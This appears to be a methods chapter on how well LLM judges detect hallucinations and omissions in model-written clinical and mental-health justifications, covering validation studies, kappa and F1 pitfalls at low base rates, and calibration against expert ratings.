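Averaging over justifications also affects the result. Suppose one justification has 2 faulty claims out of 4 and a second has none out of 12. The average of their error rates (50% and 0%) is 25%, but only 2 of the 16 claims, or 12.5%, are faulty. Kaliosis and colleagues' 3.6% is a share of all claims, so it isn't directly comparable with a rate averaged over justifications.

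An LLM judge needs a rule for statements about absence. If a post mentions no plan, "No plan is stated" is correct, but the judge might label it "not in the text" because the post has no such sentence. Jang and colleagues told their human annotators to treat these statements as claims about the source, which are supported if the thing is missing and contradicted if it is present. Justifications for suicide-risk labels often need to report such absences, so a judge without this rule could penalise the most careful ones.

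For general clinical claims, the judge needs a reference other than the post. On exam questions, Jang and colleagues first had the judge compare each claim with a human-written explanation of the answer. If that didn't settle the claim, a search program retrieved 20 passages from a collection of 346,691 medical texts, and the judge compared the claim with those. They counted a claim as fabricated if neither source could settle it. Some true claims will fall into that group, so Jang and colleagues call the resulting rate an upper bound.

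To measure coverage, the judge has to check whether each item on an expert's list of evidence appears in the justification.

### A full example from general medicine

In October 2026, Jang and colleagues used claim checking to test whether several AI agents working together hallucinate less than a single agent. Their three tasks, with 200 items each, came from general medicine, not mental health. Models answered medical exam questions, answered questions about patients' discharge notes, and looked for unsupported statements in discharge summaries.

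Each of four models did every task alone and in three kinds of group made up of its own copies: a panel of specialists with a moderator, a debate, and a hierarchy in which some agents refined others' proposals. The judge was gemma-4-31B-it, an open-weight Google model that the researchers ran on their own hardware, so no patient records went to an outside company for judging.

To validate the judge, two of the researchers labelled samples of its material without seeing its answers.

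| Type of check | Sample | Kappa between the two annotators | Average kappa between judge and annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical facts | 150 claims | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Consistency with the patient's documents | 100 claims | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Self-contradiction | 100 pairs of claims | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The judge agreed with the annotators slightly better than they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but it is a low standard, since the annotators chose the same label for only 64% of the claims. The annotators' instructions also repeated some of the judge's own rules, such as treating a drug's brand name and generic name as the same thing. An outside clinician who didn't know those rules might have agreed with the judge less. The published rates for patient documents count only contradictions, but the kappas for claims cover all three labels, so they don't show how well the judge recognised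 contradictions.

The groups did better than the single model on the task itself in 23 of 36 comparisons, but they did not consistently hallucinate less. Hallucination changed by more than the margin of error in 12 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about two. It fell in four of those, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and rose in eight, spread over the other three models.

Jang and colleagues then showed each single model the errors that the judge had flagged and asked it to answer again.

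| Model | Average change in hallucination rate when working in a group | Average change after seeing its flagged errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | −1.1 points | −2.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | +0.2 points | −1.8 points |
| Qwen3-32B | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +1.7 points | +0.3 points |

The order is the same in both columns. Jang and colleagues suggest that a group helps only if its model is good at revising text, though four models are too few to establish this. The same judge flagged the errors and scored the new answers, so some of the improvement may come from models learning to produce answers that the judge scores highly.

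Models that did better on the tasks generally hallucinated less, with correlations between −0.82 and −0.97. But when the model stayed the same and only the set-up changed, the correlation ranged from −0.82 to +0.94. So if adding a panel of agents to a risk-labelling system improves the labels, the developer can't assume that the justifications have improved too.

Whether a panel helps also depends on the type of hallucination. On the exam questions, putting DeepSeek in a panel reduced contradicted claims from 5.6% to 4.9% but raised unverifiable ones from 14.7% to 17.4%, so a study that counted only contradictions would have reported an improvement.

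### A judge of mental-health reasoning

*MIRAMIND* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a judge on material closer to risk justifications. The benchmark's 13 datasets include social-media posts with depression labels, examples of distorted thinking and psychiatry exam questions. Models write out their reasoning before they answer, and GPT-5 mini rates the reasoning from 0 to 2 on four criteria.

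To check the judge, two people separately rated 70 pieces of reasoning and then discussed their differences. One was a counsellor with more than 3,000 hours of practice, and the other had training in psychological measurement. The researchers compared the agreed scores with the judge's.

| Criterion | Same score | Cohen's kappa | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence: do the steps follow from the input and from one another? | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
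| Informativeness: do the steps add something useful? | 86% | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Step adequacy: is every step necessary? | 69% | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Terminology: does the text use only the clinical terms it needs? | 74% | 0.43 | 0.49 |

Agreement was weaker on the three criteria that depend on taste. The weighted kappas, which give partial credit for near misses, are higher, so many of the disagreements were probably by one point.

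The perfect result for coherence is surprising. When the two evaluators rated an enlarged set of 100 texts, they agreed on coherence only 85% of the time before discussion. In one case, someone had played football well but called it a "terrible game", and the model's reasoning echoed this as "bad game". One evaluator gave full marks, while the other deducted a point because the reasoning seemed to treat the player's opinion as a fact. It would be unwise to expect a judge to match every such decision in a larger sample. Even 70 matches out of 70 are compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 4%.

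A coherent justification can still contain hallucinations. Xiao and colleagues separately report how often a step contradicts the input or an earlier step, which is closer to a hallucination rate, but they didn't check that measure against the evaluators. The reported rate ranged from 0.5% to 4.1% of steps, so a few mistakes by the judge could change the ranking of the models.

### Problems that judges missed

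Some of the strongest evidence against relying on LLM judges comes from studies of replies to people seeking help, not of justifications for labels. An early study, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), asked clinical psychologists and LLM judges which of two replies was better. The judges agreed with the psychologists 64% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

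In *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test. They had 100 mental-health professionals rate replies to 100 real questions from an online counselling forum. Human therapists and three LLMs wrote the replies, and each reply was rated by five professionals. Nine LLM judges then rated the same replies by the same criteria.

Most of the judges gave higher scores than the professionals did. They often gave LLM-written replies perfect or nearly perfect marks for factual consistency, and all of them gave every source the lowest possible toxicity score, even where professionals had flagged harmful language. When asked to pick out problematic sentences, most judges found none of the toxic or factually wrong ones that at least two professionals had flagged, though some caught a few cases of unauthorised medical advice.

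Li and colleagues add that every judge ranked Gemini-1.5-Pro above GPT-4, while the professionals ranked it below. This is weaker evidence than the missed sentences, because the professionals' average scores for the two models were nearly the same, at 3.26 and 3.28 out of 5.

In a second test, ten professionals wrote 120 questions designed to provoke particular faults, such as recommending a drug or speculating about symptoms. Eight LLM judges, given a definition and an example of each fault, checked the models' replies for it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best F1, at 0.50. Experts found the fault in roughly 26% of the replies, so a program that flagged every reply would have had an F1 of about 0.42. The highest accuracy was 74%, which a program could match by flagging nothing.

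These judges had to identify what a counsellor shouldn't say, which is harder than finding "I'm not planning anything" in a post. But a judge that detects invented plans may still be poor at spotting wrong inferences, because that also takes clinical judgement.

### A detector trained on human labels

*Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, the other study of chatbot replies, tried to improve on an LLM judge's verdicts. Of its 4,418 samples, 87 (1.97%) were hallucinations. GPT-4o-mini, acting as the judge, found 9.3% of the hallucinations, with an F1 of 0.169. It called one reply mostly accurate even though the chatbot had introduced itself as "a licensed mental health professional".

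The researchers then had an LLM score each reply on features that human experts look for, such as contradictions, invented names, hedging and an unprofessional tone, instead of asking only whether the reply was a hallucination. A conventional classifier learned from human labels how much weight to give each feature, and its F1 was 0.717.

This is a large improvement over the judge, but the detector still may not work well in practice. The accuracy figures apply to a test set in which half the replies were hallucinations. Flagging every reply in such a set gives an F1 of 0.667, and a classifier that used only simple text statistics, such as length and punctuation, got 0.661. The next table gives estimates of the results if the detector made errors at the same rates on the full collection.

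| | Balanced set of 174 replies | All 4,418 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations found, out of 87 | 59 | 59 |
| False alarms | 18 | About 885 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 77% | 6% |
| F1 | 0.72 | 0.11 |

Someone using the detector would have to read about 16 flagged replies for each hallucination they found. The detector might still be worth using, since it would cut the reading from 4,418 replies to about 940, but it would miss 28 of the 87 hallucinations.

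The study also reports an F1 of only 0.15 for GPT-5 as a judge. GPT-5's accuracy was 94%, which is possible only if most of the replies it judged were sound, so its F1 isn't comparable with the trained detector's 0.717. On a similar mix of sound and unsound replies, the detector's F1 would probably be below 0.2 as well.

Omissions were harder to detect. The best F1 was 0.637, lower than the 0.667 that flagging every item in a balanced set would give. The detector's accuracy of 64.5% was still better than chance.

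### Pointing to the evidence

A judge's verdict is easier to trust if it comes with the words that support it, because a clinician can check them without rereading the whole interview. *AnchorSIPS* (Oliveira, Fong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can cite such evidence when they assess psychosis risk. Its 10,000 synthetic interviews each have 24 questions about symptoms. A program fixed the patient's symptoms and the correct decisions before an LLM wrote the patient's answers, so the researchers knew which turns of the conversation supported each decision.

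Seven models read 200 of these interviews, filled in an assessment form and cited the supporting turns. Two of them returned almost empty forms. The other five were good at deciding whether a patient had clear psychotic symptoms, with F1 scores of 0.89 to 0.93. The best F1 for citing the right turns was only 0.290, from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Ministral 8B had the highest F1 for the final high-risk diagnosis (0.579) but the lowest for citations (0.126).

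The citation score counts only the patient's answer as evidence, so a model that also cites the interviewer's question loses precision. But a model that cited every correct answer along with its question would still have a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. This strict rule alone can't explain a score of 0.290.

A single prompt asked the models to fill in the whole form at once, and Oliveira and colleagues expect a system that first extracts evidence and then cites it to do better. The evidence in the dataset is also open to dispute. When three trained reviewers judged whether excerpts supported 15 of the decisions, pairs of reviewers agreed 57% of the time.

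### When is a judge good enough?

Jang and colleagues use human agreement as the standard, which is reasonable when the humans agree well. If two experts have a kappa of 0.41, matching them shows only that the judge is about as inconsistent as they are. The experts should also be independent of the people who wrote the judge's prompt.

When hallucinations are rare, accuracy and kappa aren't enough to evaluate a judge. A developer also needs its recall, which is the share of real hallucinations it flags, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound claims it flags. Suppose 400 of 10,000 claims are hallucinations. A judge with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% flags 360 hallucinations and 480 sound claims. The measured hallucination rate is then 8.4% instead of 4%, and more than half of the flags are wrong.

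Whether that is good enough depends on the use:

- To screen justifications before a clinician reads them, a judge needs high recall, above all for serious errors such as an invented denial of a plan. False alarms cost time but are less dangerous.
- To estimate a model's hallucination rate, a judge can make many errors if researchers measure them and correct for them.
- To compare two models, the judge has to make errors at similar rates for both. If it catches 90% of one model's crude inventions but only 50% of another's subtle ones, and it raises no false alarms, two models with the same true rate of 4% will appear to have rates of 3.6% and 2%.

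The test should use the same kind of source text that the judge will later be used on and include justifications for wrong labels. It should measure recall separately for contradictions, unsupported additions and wrong inferences, since a judge can detect one type well and another poorly.

Measuring a judge's recall takes a lot of expert time. If 4% of claims are hallucinated, experts would have to read about 500 random claims to find 20 hallucinations. Even then, if the judge catches 18 of the 20, its true recall could plausibly be from 70% to 97%. Planting errors is quicker, but planted errors may be easier to notice than real ones.

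### Calibrating a judge with expert ratings

A small expert-rated sample can correct the rate that a judge reports. The judge first labels every claim. Experts then check a random sample of the flagged claims and another of the unflagged ones, without seeing which are which. The corrected rate is

flagged share × p₁ + unflagged share × p₀,

where p₁ is the proportion of hallucinations that experts find in the flagged sample and p₀ is the proportion they find in the unflagged sample. With the judge from the example above, the result might look like this:

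| | Flagged by the judge | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 840 | 9,160 |
| Claims that experts check | 150 | 350 |
| Hallucinations that experts find | 64 | 2 |
| Estimated hallucinations among all claims | 358 | 52 |

The estimate is 410 hallucinations in 10,000 claims, or 4.1%, which is close to the true 4%. Experts have to check unflagged claims too, to find the hallucinations the judge missed.

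The margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points. If the experts had rated 500 randomly chosen claims without a judge, it would have been about 1.7 points, and they would have needed roughly 1,750 claims to reduce it to 0.9. These figures are for independent claims. If errors cluster, the margins would be wider.

With a poor judge, such as one with GPT-4o-mini's 9% recall on the chatbot replies, the margin of error would stay at about 1.7 points. The corrected rate would still be right on average, but it would depend almost entirely on the experts' ratings.

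Expert ratings can also improve the judge's individual verdicts. In the study of chatbot replies, three LLMs scored each reply on six qualities. Their majority vote had an F1 of 0.37, while a classifier trained on human labels to combine their scores reached 0.73. Part of that gain may come from flagging more replies, which raises F1 in a balanced set. But the classifier also gave a hallucinated reply a higher score than a sound one 79% of the time.

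Putting labelled examples in the prompt is simpler but works less consistently. Eight examples raised GPT-5's F1 from 0.23 to 0.52 on a second set of replies, but they hardly helped GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o on the first. Researchers need to set aside some ratings for testing the judge, because they can't test it on ratings they used to write the prompt, choose a cutoff or train a classifier.

A calibration may not hold for new material. GPT-4o-mini found 9.3% of the hallucinations in one set of chatbot replies and 1.6% in another. Researchers therefore need new expert ratings when they change the judge, the model that writes the justifications, or the type of source text. The experts' mistakes also affect the corrected rate. If they overlook a fifth of the hallucinations, a true rate of 4% will be estimated at about 3.2%, however good the judge is.
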